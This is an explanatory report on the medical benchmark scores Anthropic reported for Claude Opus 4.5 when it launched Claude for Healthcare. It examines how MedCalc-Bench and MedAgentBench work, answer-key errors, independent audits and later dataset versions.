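# Claude Opus 4.5's medical benchmark results at the launch of Claude for Healthcare

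## What Anthropic reported in January 2026

On 11 January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, a set of software tools for hospitals and clinics, health insurers, and companies that build medical software. The company supported the launch with results from two medical benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model at the time. The model scored 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient note and computes a clinical value or score, and 92.3% on MedAgentBench, in which a model carries out tasks in a simulated patient record system.

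### The product and its uses

The launch coincided with the start of the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* that OpenAI had unveiled its own health product only days earlier. "These are not new models or even new products," Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. He described the release as a set of connectors, which let Claude read from outside databases and platforms.

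The healthcare connectors give Claude access to the US government's database of what Medicare covers, the ICD-10 codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the national registry of healthcare providers. Customers can also connect Claude to PubMed, an index of medical literature. Anthropic sells all this to providers and insurers as "HIPAA-ready", referring to the US medical privacy law, so that they can use Claude on identifiable patient data.

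Anthropic's launch announcement, *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026), lists several uses. For prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before paying for certain treatments and prescriptions, Claude would look up the coverage rules, check them against the patient's record and propose a decision for the insurer's reviewer. When a provider appeals an insurer's refusal to pay a claim, Claude gathers the records, policies and guidelines that support the case. Claude can also sort patients' messages, referrals and handoffs between staff, and pick out the urgent ones. Startups can build on the model, for instance to write up notes from a recorded consultation.

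Paying subscribers in the United States can give Claude access to their own lab results and health records through the partner companies HealthEx and Function, and Anthropic was adding links to Apple's and Android's health apps. Claude can then summarise a patient's medical history, explain test results or prepare questions for an appointment. In February 2026 Anthropic edited the announcement to clarify that "HIPAA-ready" applied to the products for providers and insurers.

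The benchmark scores therefore describe Opus 4.5 as a general model, without the new connectors. The tests also match the named uses only loosely. MedAgentBench comes closest, since prior authorization and appeals both involve finding facts in a patient's record. But neither benchmark includes an insurer's coverage policy, a denied claim or an inbox of messages to sort by urgency.

### Why Anthropic chose simulations

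Anthropic wrote that tests of "agentic performance" on detailed simulations of medical and scientific work best capture the model's progress, because this performance "correlates most closely to real-world usefulness". An agent is an AI model that works in steps, calling software tools and reading the results before it acts again. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford paper that introduced that benchmark, uses a case of pneumonia to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can answer a question about the usual hospital treatment, while an agent could calculate the patient's risk scores, check for allergies and drug interactions, look up earlier culture results, and queue the antibiotic orders for a physician to review and sign.

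An agent of this kind has to work inside an electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital or clinic uses to store patients' data and place orders. Programs read and write these records through a standard format and interface called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). They send one type of request to fetch data, such as a patient's latest potassium level, and another to add something, such as an order for potassium tablets. Jiang and colleagues built their simulated record system on FHIR because most commercial EHR vendors support it.

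A good reason to prefer tests like this to medical exam questions is that the best models now score so high on the older question-and-answer benchmarks that the results no longer separate them. *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that recent models score above 95% on MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions.

The announcement asserts that performance on simulated tasks correlates with usefulness in practice, but it cites no study that measured this. MedCalc-Bench is also an odd example of an agentic test, because the model gets one note and one question, returns one answer, and has no record system to act in. Anthropic's version is "agentic" mainly because the model could write and run code while working out its answer.

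### The test conditions

According to a note under the results chart, Anthropic ran its Claude 4.5 models with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and 64,000 of them would fill a short book. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, DeepLearning.AI's description of Opus 4.5, lists 64,000 tokens as the most the model can produce at once, so Anthropic tested it at or near its limit. A hospital that pays by the token and needs quick replies might well choose a lower setting, but the announcement gives no scores for one.

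The note also specifies "native tool use". Tool use is a model's ability to call outside software, and "native" presumably means that Claude called its tools through its own built-in interface. The Stanford researchers had instead written a simple program to pass requests back and forth. For MedCalc-Bench, the tool was a Python interpreter. Language models often make mistakes when they calculate logarithms or powers token by token, while Python does that arithmetic exactly. Opus 4.5 still had to find the right values in the patient note and apply the right formula.

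MedAgentBench reports its scores as pass@1, the share of tasks that a model completes correctly on a single attempt. Benchmarks for other kinds of work often use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds and can give much higher scores. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Jiang and colleagues allow one attempt because a single wrong action in a clinic can have serious consequences.

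### Where the two figures come from

Anthropic described the tests in the text of its announcement but published the scores only in a chart. This probably explains why the press disagreed about which score belonged to which test.

On the day of the launch, Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* in the trade magazine R&D World, reported that Opus 4.5 had 92.3% accuracy on medical calculations and scored 61.3% on complex agentic tasks. Shapiro (2026), in *Anthropic Launches HIPAA-Ready Claude Agents and Tools for Healthcare and Life Sciences* on the site AiNews, gave 61.3% for calculations and 92.3% for agentic tasks, as did Buntz in a second article two days after the first. A later audit of the calculation benchmark, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, also lists Opus 4.5 at 61.3% and labels the figure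 a company evaluation.

| Account | MedCalc-Bench | MedAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Buntz, 11 January | 92.3% | 61.3% |
| Buntz, 13 January | 61.3% | 92.3% |
| Shapiro | 61.3% | 92.3% |
| Krohn-Grimberghe | 61.3% | not covered |

The history of the two benchmarks shows that 61.3% was not Opus 4.5's MedAgentBench score. When Jiang and colleagues first ran MedAgentBench, the best of their twelve models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a much older Claude model, with 69.67%. A score of 61.3% for Opus 4.5 would have been more than eight points lower, and Anthropic would hardly have presented that as progress. Counting sources wouldn't settle the question, since they all go back to the same chart.

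The calculation benchmark supports the same conclusion. Krohn-Grimberghe collected the published MedCalc-Bench results, which come from several versions of the dataset, and the highest was just under 74%. A score of 92.3% would have put Opus 4.5 more than 18 points above that, and Anthropic would surely have mentioned such a lead in words.

The mix-up also affected the argument in Buntz's first article. He reasoned that 92.3% meant "one wrong answer in 13 calculations", an error rate too high for drug dosing or risk scoring, where validated calculators make practically no errors. He took the 61.3% as a sign that Claude was a capable drafting assistant whose work on complex tasks needed review.

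With the swapped figures corrected, the benchmark's grading marked about two in five calculations wrong, which on its face makes his first objection much stronger. However, the answer key contains many errors, so some of those answers were probably correct. The one-in-13 failure rate applies to the tasks in patient records. The figure he used for his second point therefore no longer supports it, but Anthropic itself was giving similar advice. "Our guidance is not to just let Claude run open-loop," Kauderer-Abrams said at the company's conference event, as Buntz reported in the second article. He was talking about clinical trial documents and dealings with the US drug regulator.

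### How large the improvement was

Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "a major forward step". News reports repeated the claim in similar terms, and so did Microsoft's *Bridging the gap between AI and medicine*, which advertised Claude on Microsoft's cloud service. None of them gave the earlier models' scores.

Part of the chart can be recovered from an academic audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025). It gives Anthropic's MedCalc-Bench scores as 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which puts Opus 4.5 ahead by 6.9 and 13.4 percentage points. Sonnet and Haiku are smaller, cheaper models of the same generation, so these gaps mostly reflect what a customer gains by paying for the largest model and don't measure progress between generations.

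Ye and colleagues also ran the two smaller models on the original version of the benchmark. Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7%, fairly close to Anthropic's figure. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6%, eight points above Anthropic's figure for that model and slightly above its figure for Opus 4.5. Differences in prompts, tools or settings are the likely cause. Anthropic's ranking of the three models is probably sound, since the company tested them under the same stated conditions. Comparisons between Anthropic's scores and another laboratory's are much weaker evidence, because a different set-up can change a score by more than the gap between two models.

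No account gives Anthropic's MedAgentBench score for any other Claude model. The only earlier comparison is Stanford's 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which is 22.6 points below Opus 4.5. Some of that difference must come from the set-up. The Stanford team used a deliberately simple agent program and a model without extended thinking, while Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a large reasoning budget and native tools. It is unclear how much Opus 4.5 improved on its immediate predecessors on either test.

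Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 with extended thinking gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on the company's own honesty evaluations. A footnote cites the model's system card, the long document of test results that accompanies a release, for these evaluations. In the life sciences, Anthropic reported better accuracy on its internal tests of scientific figure interpretation, computational biology and protein understanding. It also showed results on SpatialBench, a set of 146 spatial biology problems that the company LatchBio released in December 2025.

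### What the announcement left out

Anthropic did not say which dataset version it used. This matters for MedCalc-Bench because the benchmark's creators began publishing revised versions in November 2025, two months before the launch. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations. When they ran Claude models on both versions, the scores on 1.2 were much higher than those in Anthropic's chart. They infer, probably correctly, that Anthropic used the original version, 1.0.

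Anthropic also omitted the number of runs and any error bars. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a careful evaluator repeats the test and reports the spread. The 92.3% score matches 277 correct out of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, which fits a single run, although an average over several runs could produce the same figure. Even if the model always gave the same answers, a test of limited size would have sampling error. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 1.5 percentage points for p = 0.923 and n = 300, so the 95% margin is roughly three points either way. The margin is also about three points for MedCalc-Bench, with p = 0.613 and the 1,047 questions of the original test set. Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 in the chart is larger than chance would readily explain, but a difference of one or two points between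 models would mean very little.

The announcement doesn't compare Opus 4.5 with any model from OpenAI or Google, and the chart's note mentions only Claude 4.5 models. Other published figures suggest that Opus 4.5's lead on MedAgentBench, if it had one, was small. *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a suite of medical benchmarks, cites a follow-up to the original Stanford paper in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 91.0%, and 98.0% once the researchers gave their agent a memory component. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, seven months before Opus 4.5, and had no extended reasoning mode. The set-ups differ, so these scores don't show that GPT-4.1 was the better agent, but they do show that 92.3% was not obviously out of other models' reach in January 2026.

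Finally, the announcement gives no clinician baseline, so readers can't tell how many of the 300 record tasks a nurse or doctor would complete correctly under the same rules, or how a physician with a calculator would score on the 1,047 questions. Buntz made this point on the day of the launch, adding that clinicians rely on calculators built into the record system because people make mistakes under time pressure. Anthropic did include a human baseline in *Claude for Life Sciences*, its October 2025 announcement of the sister product. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on a test about laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for humans and 0.74 for the older Sonnet 4.

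## How MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculation

Doctors often need to calculate a number from facts about a patient, such as an estimate of kidney function before choosing a drug dose, or a score for how dangerous a patient's chest pain is. They use published equations and points systems called medical calculators, which they often look up on the website MDCalc. *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could apply 55 of the calculators that MDCalc lists as popular to written patient notes.

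### One item, step by step

Each item has a patient note and a question. Ye and colleagues reprint one about an 87-year-old man who entered hospital with a high fever and liver trouble. The note covers his case from medical history and examination to the causes of his death, and includes his height (163 cm), weight (48 kg) and creatinine (1.4 mg/dL). Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The model has to use the Cockcroft-Gault equation to calculate the man's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood his kidneys clear of creatinine each minute.

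Since the question names the equation, the model doesn't have to decide which calculator suits the patient. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a later benchmark, adds that step and scores how often a model picks an appropriate calculator. In MedCalc-Bench the model only has to remember the formula, which appears in neither the note nor the question. For a man, it is:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

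For a woman, the result is 0.85 times as large.

An invented patient with rounder numbers shows the remaining steps. He is 70 years old, weighs 70 kg, is 175 cm tall and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The benchmark's Cockcroft-Gault questions include a rule about weight. For an overweight patient the model should use an adjusted weight, for an underweight patient the actual weight, and for anyone in between the lower of the actual weight and the "ideal" weight for their height. This man's body mass index is 70 ÷ 1.75² = 22.9, which is normal. The usual formula for a man's ideal weight, 50 kg plus 2.3 kg for every inch above five feet, gives 70.5 kg. His actual weight is slightly lower, so it goes into the equation:

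(140 − 70) × 70 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 4,900 ÷ 100.8 = 48.6 mL/min

The weight rule would matter more if he were heavier. If he weighed 95 kg, using his actual weight would give 66.0 mL/min, while using his adjusted weight (ideal weight plus 40% of the excess) would give 55.7 mL/min.

A program then grades the final answer. For equations like this one, it accepts anything within 5% of the reference answer, which here means 46.2 to 51.0. The model gets no partial credit for choosing the correct formula or reading the note correctly.

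Suppose the note also describes an earlier admission, when the man's creatinine was 1.1. A model that uses this older value gets 4,900 ÷ 79.2 = 61.9 mL/min and fails, although its formula and arithmetic are correct. In a clinic, an answer 27% too high would make the kidneys look healthier than they are, and a doctor who trusted it might prescribe too much of a drug that the kidneys remove.

Models do make this mistake. Krohn-Grimberghe describes an item about a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient clinic and 2.0 when he came to the emergency department six days later. The benchmark requires values from the first day of admission. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the clinic's figure, which doubles the answer from 30.3 to 60.6. When Krohn-Grimberghe asked it when the patient was first admitted, it gave the date of the clinic visit. The correct calculation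 still needs data from both visits, because the man's height and weight appear only in the clinic record.

Nineteen of the 55 calculators are points systems, which require an exact answer. One is the HEART score, which rates chest pain from 0 to 10. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an item about a 47-year-old man with a normal heart tracing and a high level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. He gets one point for his age, two for the troponin, and two more, instead of one, if he has at least three risk factors. The note mentions diabetes and high blood pressure, but the model has to infer the third, high cholesterol, from his use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model that Zhong and colleagues tested missed this and answered 4 instead of 5, so it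 received no credit. Arguably a doctor could defend the 4, since guidelines recommend such drugs for most people over 40 with diabetes, whatever their cholesterol.

### Where the notes and answers come from

The original test set has 1,047 items, with up to 20 for each calculator. They vary a great deal in what the model has to read:

| Type of calculation | Calculators | Items | Average note, in words | Accepted answer |
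|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 19 | 327 | 891 | Within 5% |
| Physical measurements | 12 | 240 | 419 | Within 5% |
| Dates, such as a baby's due date | 3 | 60 | 25 | Exact |
| Drug doses | 2 | 40 | 31 | Within 5% |
| Risk scores | 12 | 240 | 422 | Exact |
| Severity scores | 4 | 80 | 263 | Exact |
| Diagnostic scores | 3 | 60 | 626 | Exact |

Equations need one to seven facts about the patient, while points systems need three to 31. Scores with many facts to check are harder even for a careful reader, because one mistake can make the total wrong. A model that judged each of 31 criteria correctly 97.5% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 31 right in 46% of cases.

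Khandekar and colleagues collected about 180,000 public patient notes, mostly case reports from medical journals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, the stronger GPT-4 extracted the values, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. A script for each calculator then computed the reference answer. The search found no usable notes for 21 calculators, so the team generated 20 notes from templates for each of ten, and clinicians wrote 20 for each of the other eleven.

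At least 420 of the 1,047 items, or 40%, concern invented patients. The real notes come from published case reports, which are unlike most hospital records. Authors of case reports explain the case to readers who have never met the patient, whereas a working record is full of copied text, abbreviations and contradictory entries. Reading a hospital chart is probably harder than reading the benchmark's notes.

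### The first results, from 2024

Khandekar and colleagues tested eight models, and GPT-4 did best. It got 20.8% of the items right when it had to answer at once, 37.9% when it could reason step by step, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a solved example for the same calculator. In that last setting, it got 77.5% of the physical measurements right but only 27.5% of the severity scores.

The team also sorted the wrong answers by cause. GPT-4 did the sorting, and it agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 200. When an answer contained several mistakes, only the earliest counted. The table shows each cause as a share of all items:

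| First mistake by GPT-4 | Without an example | With a solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong value from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |

A solved example shows the model the formula, which likely explains why formula mistakes fell most. Arithmetic mistakes doubled, probably because the model more often reached the arithmetic step with the right formula and values.

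Khandekar and colleagues concluded that none of the models was good enough for clinical use, and wrote that passing the benchmark should be "a necessary (but not sufficient) condition" for using a model for medical calculations. A high score, including one that a company advertises, therefore wouldn't show that a model is safe to use, though a low score on a sound test would be a warning.

### What Python fixes

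Anthropic let Opus 4.5 write and run Python code, which prevents arithmetic errors. Krohn-Grimberghe reports that GLM-4.7, working without tools, calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. One error of less than 1% would be harmless, but several in a long formula can push the answer outside the 5% band.

In his survey of published results, GPT-4 with no solved example scored 48.5% on the original test set when it could run code, almost 11 points more than the 37.9% it scored by reasoning alone. That gain is roughly in line with the 8% of items on which its first mistake was arithmetic.

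Python doesn't help with the other steps. In the invented case above, a model that chose the older value of 1.1 would still get 61.9 with Python. And if the reference answer is wrong, a correct calculation is marked wrong whether or not the model used Python. Few of Opus 4.5's failures can have been arithmetic slips, so most must come from forgotten or mismatched formulas, misread notes and errors in the answer key.

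### Errors in the answer key

Ye and colleagues, who include three physicians, checked the original answer key in stages. They first had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro independently check every item for mistakes, giving each copy the note, the question, the reference answer and the values behind that answer. They flagged an answer if at least four copies rejected it, which gave 279 flagged answers (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators.

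Copies of Gemini then solved the items from scratch, without seeing the reference answers. The copies mostly agreed with each other on 887 of the 1,047 items. On 220 of these, their answer differed from the reference answer by more than 5%, and on another 66 they concluded that the note didn't support any answer. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test.

One of the examples concerns the anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood that doctors correct for the protein albumin. The note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 had mistaken the haemoglobin value, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, which is impossibly high for a living person, and the script used it to compute a reference answer of −2.75. Another item requires a correction to a patient's sodium level that applies when blood sugar is very high, but this patient's blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Refusing to answer either question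 would be sensible, but the grading program would mark a refusal wrong.

The physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed items themselves, mostly without seeing either answer. Their results agreed with the original key on 10 and with Gemini's on 37. They often commented that an item had no single right answer. Some patient notes cover weeks of illness, and the question doesn't specify the day. Some rules have also changed. Older American guidance multiplies a high dose of methadone by 12 to get the equivalent morphine dose, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7.

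This is strong evidence that the key has many errors, but the exact rate is less certain. Only one physician judged each item, and the 50 items were ones on which the two keys differed sharply. A majority vote among five copies of Gemini also can't catch a rule that Gemini consistently gets wrong. On the other hand, the researchers left out of their error count the 160 items on which the copies gave different answers, and some of those reference answers must be wrong too.

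The errors also affect models trained on the benchmark, which includes about 10,000 training items made in the same way. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same items. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the 50 items with physicians' answers, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second scored 51.9%.

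### What 61.3% means

A score of 61.3% corresponds to 642 correct answers out of 1,047, if Anthropic used the original test set, as Ye and colleagues infer. Sampling error is about three points either way, which gives a range of 58% to 64%. That range assumes the items are independent, but they come in blocks of up to 20 per calculator. A model that gets one formula wrong can miss a full block of 20, worth almost two points. The score could easily have differed by more than three points if the test had used a different set of 55 calculators.

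Errors in the answer key matter much more. If all 286 flagged answers are wrong, someone who solved every item correctly would match the key on only 761 items and score 73%. The physicians agreed with the original key on a fifth of the flagged answers they checked. If that proportion holds for the rest, the same person would score about 78%. Opus 4.5's 642 correct answers would be 84% of the attainable total in the first case and 78% in the second. These are rough estimates, since Opus 4.5 may have matched a few wrong answers in the key by making the same mistakes, and there are probably more errors among the 160 items left out.

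On the same estimate, the faulty answer key accounts for between 22 and 27 of the 38.7 points Opus 4.5 lost, though the model may have got some of those items wrong anyway.

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues also tested the effect directly by running four leading models on the 887 items and grading the same outputs against both keys. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected one. The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high, because the 887 items leave out those that were hardest to settle with Gemini. Even so, although Opus 4.5 scored 61.3%, the share of calculations it gets wrong on these notes, without a formula to consult, is closer to one in five than two in five.

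### The case that the test measures memory

Krohn-Grimberghe observes that no physician memorises a formula like APACHE-II, which rates how ill an intensive-care patient is from a long list of measurements. Physicians enter the values into a calculator that others have already checked. If a language model fails because it can't remember the coefficients, the failure may not reveal much about its medical ability.

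His audit has two parts. First, he compared the code of all 55 calculators with the original publications, MDCalc or clinical guidelines, and wrote tests for each calculator. He found and fixed over 20 errors: nine in formulas or logic, five programming bugs, three wrong thresholds, and several rounding errors. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which scores a patient's long-term illnesses, someone had misspelled "liver_disease" as "liver_diease", so the program never found the entry and gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. In the calculator that converts opioid doses into the equivalent amount of morphine, the factor for fentanyl patches was 0.13 instead of 2.4. As a result, a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour counted as about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60 mg.

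A few of the other entries on his list are closer to updates than errors. For example, he replaced one version of the MELD score for liver disease with a newer one, but using the older version would hardly be a medical mistake. The spelling error and the fentanyl factor are clear faults, and they complement the findings of Ye and colleagues, who mostly looked at individual answers.

The second part is an experiment that he calls open-book prompting. He gave models the usual note and question, and added the calculator's specification, with its formula or scoring table and the units for each value. He tested two mid-range models from Zhipu AI on MedCalc-Bench Verified, the benchmark's later revised version with 1,100 items:

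| Model | Items | Formula from memory | Formula supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% |

Detailed instructions on how to read the note and choose the right visit raised GLM-4.6V's score only slightly, to 82.0%. Krohn-Grimberghe therefore attributes nearly all of the overall gain to the formula.

That left 198 items that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. He gave them to a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, with web search and other tools, and it solved 140. Of the remaining 58, he attributed 19 to faults in the benchmark and 29 to real mistakes by the model, and considered ten too ambiguous to classify. Adding the 140 to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Counting the faulty and ambiguous items as correct raises the total to 97.4%. He presents these two figures as the range for the best score that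 current models could reach.

He concludes that about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty come from recalling formulas, 5 to 13 from arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 from reading the note, which he considers closest to clinical reasoning.

### How well the argument holds up

One researcher did the audit over four weekends. Language models did much of the code review, literature search and writing, and GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own failures informed the final sorting of the 58 errors. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and anyone can check a bug such as a misspelled variable, but the breakdown into percentages deserves less trust.

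The 51.9% starting score is hard to interpret because both models had access to Python and Krohn-Grimberghe didn't record whether they used it. He suspects that GLM-4.6V did, which would explain why it beat its successor by 16 points when neither had the formula. If GLM-4.6V ran code more often once it had the formula, part of the 30-point gain came from better arithmetic.

The ceiling has a different weakness, because it combines the successes of two models. GPT-5.2-Thinking never attempted the 902 items that GLM-4.6V had solved, and the calculation assumes it would get them all right. If it failed 3% of them, the lower figure would drop from 94.7% to 92.3%. No single model reached this ceiling in his tests, and he didn't run Opus 4.5 or any other leading model on the whole test with the formulas supplied.

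It is also unclear how much of the gain came from making up for poor recall. The specifications were taken from the benchmark's own code, so they included not only the formula but also which of several valid versions the answer key follows and where it sets its thresholds. A model may know two versions of a kidney equation and still fail because it picked the one the answer key doesn't use. Krohn-Grimberghe lists such conflicts among the main causes of failure, but he counts them as failures of recall in his breakdown.

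Still, Zhong and colleagues provide good independent support for the main point. They tested Qwen3-8B on Verified without tools. It scored 31.6% when it reasoned step by step, and 62.7% when the prompt also included a solved example for the same calculator. This 31-point gain is close to Krohn-Grimberghe's 30, and Python can't have contributed to it.

In another experiment, they tested calculation without requiring the model to read notes. They asked GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model, to write a program for each of the 55 calculators from memory, and then fed these programs the correct values for every patient. Only 74.5% of the answers were right, though here too some of the errors came from rounding and other conventions of the answer key. When GPT-5.5 could look up the rules online and correct its programs against eight solved training items per calculator, the figure rose to 94.9%.

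Krohn-Grimberghe is probably right that a model working without references loses more points over formulas and conventions than over reading. But the original version's faulty answer key likely lowered Opus 4.5's score more than either kind of error.

The benchmark is still useful. Some doctors will paste a note into a chatbot and ask for a score without supplying the formula, as Khandekar and colleagues anticipated, and a model that confidently applies the wrong formula could do harm. The closed-book test measures that risk imperfectly. A hospital can learn much less from it about a system that sends the patient's values to a validated calculator, which is how clinicians already work and how a careful developer would build the product.

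In either case, the model still has to read the note correctly. Zhong and colleagues combined GPT-5.5's improved programs with a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to extract values from notes. The system extracted 97.5% of the values correctly but got only 86.7% of the final answers right. Of its 146 failures, 80 involved a misread note. These errors were concentrated in scores that depend on judgement about symptoms, timing and earlier illnesses, like the HEART score above. A validated calculator can't catch such a mistake, because it computes the score from whatever values it receives.

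The other 66 failures came from errors in the generated programs or format mismatches with the expected answer. One program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone, the weaker drug. It converted a dose to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, but the reference answer was 6.03 mg. Code written by a language model gives the same answer every time it runs, but unlike a validated calculator, it still needs to be checked.

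Krohn-Grimberghe proposes giving every model the formula and scoring the extracted values separately from the final answer. That would be a better test for buyers of clinical software, because it would show hospitals whether a model misreads patient notes, a problem they can't fix by adding a calculator.

### Other scores and later versions

Version 1.2, one of the creators' corrected datasets, has 1,100 items. So does Verified, which followed in December 2025 and has since been revised several times. *Medmarks* describes the 1,100-item set as having exactly 20 items for each of the 55 calculators. Ye and colleagues complain that the release notes are short and don't explain how the creators revised the answers. Verified still has errors. In Krohn-Grimberghe's audit, both models failed 58 items, ten of them because two parts of the APACHE-II program use different names for the same entry,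 so patients never get their points for chronic illness.

Anthropic moved to Verified soon after the healthcare launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published on 17 February, lists scores of 86.24% for that model and 85.24% for Claude Opus 4.6, both averaged over five runs with Python. This time the company specified the dataset and the number of runs. It also reported that both models improved on the 4.5 generation, so Opus 4.5's score on Verified must be below 85.24%.

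Set beside other published results, the January figure looks like this:

| Model and method | Dataset | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a solved example | Original | 50.9% | Khandekar and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with Python | Unstated, probably original | 61.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Python | Original | 62.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with a set of medical tools | Original | 67.7% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
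| DeepSeek-R1 with training on the benchmark's own items | Original | 74.0% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Python | Version 1.2 | 80.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V with the formula supplied | Verified | 81.5% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Python | Verified | 85.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python | Verified | 86.2% | Anthropic |
| Qwen3-8B with generated calculators | Verified | 86.7% | Zhong and colleagues |

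These scores can't be used to rank the models. Sonnet 4.5 appears twice, with the same prompt and tools, and its scores differ by 18 points because the dataset changed. Haiku 4.5 rose from 50.7% to 65.3% in the same comparison. The dataset change probably also explains most of the apparent 25-point jump from Opus 4.5 in January to Sonnet 4.6 in February.

Experts can't always tell which version of MedCalc-Bench a score comes from. A Stanford leaderboard for medical models lists scores of about 35% for models that answer without tools or examples. Krohn-Grimberghe takes these to be scores on the Verified version, but Ye and colleagues write that the leaderboard's creators used the original.

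Even on the same dataset, testing methods differ too much for a fair comparison. *MEDIC* (2024), a broader set of medical tests, includes MedCalc-Bench and only instructs models to think step by step, while other teams allow Python, web search or solved examples. The 74.0% for DeepSeek-R1 comes from a paper that its authors withdrew from a conference after reviewers questioned its novelty, and the model had been trained on thousands of items that use the same 55 calculators. A model can learn medicine from such training, but also the mistakes in the answer key. Researchers continue to build training material for the task. Zhong and colleagues mention MedCalc-Eval, a 2025 project that includes an interactive environment for training models.

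The comparison at the bottom of the table is the most informative because all three top scores come from the same, or nearly the same, version of the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues' system scored half a point higher than Sonnet 4.6, a difference they rightly call too small to mean anything. Qwen3-8B, the model that read the notes, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. It scored 31.6% by itself, but with a calculator for each question and some training in reading the notes, it matched one of the strongest commercial models of early 2026.

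## How MedAgentBench tests work in patient records

MedAgentBench gives the model an instruction and access to a simulated hospital record system, where it has to find the facts itself. In MedCalc-Bench, the model is given a patient note and only has to read and calculate. Half of MedAgentBench's tasks end with an answer, such as a lab value. The other half can also require the model to add something to the record, such as a prescription.

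### The simulated record system

The records come from 100 real Stanford patients, with identifying details removed. *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the total at 785,000 entries, or about 7,850 per patient. According to *Medmarks*, they cover five years of lab results, vital signs, diagnoses, and orders for procedures and medications. Almost all of this is structured data with a code, a value and a date, and there are no doctors' notes. MedAgentBench therefore involves searching with little reading, so it overlaps very little with MedCalc-Bench, the other medical test in Anthropic's chart, which involves reading but no searching.

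An agent accesses patient records on a FHIR server through nine functions. Six search for patients, diagnoses, lab results, vital signs, procedures and medication orders. The other three add vital signs, medication orders and service requests, FHIR's term for orders such as lab tests and referrals. The agent gets one attempt at each task, with at most eight rounds. In each round, it either sends a request or finishes with an answer. It fails the task if it sends an invalid request or runs out of rounds.

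Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the tasks, which fall into ten categories of 30. The tasks in a category share a template, so they differ mainly in the patient. In some categories, the agent must report personal details, a recent lab value or an average of several glucose readings. In others, it must record a new measurement, refer the patient to a specialist, or order a test or drug.

### One task, from instruction to grade

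One category concerns potassium, which the heart needs for a steady rhythm. *MedAgentBench v2*, a follow-up by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, whose team includes three of the original researchers, reprints the instruction. The agent must check the patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium. It must also "pair this order" with a blood test at 8 am the next day.

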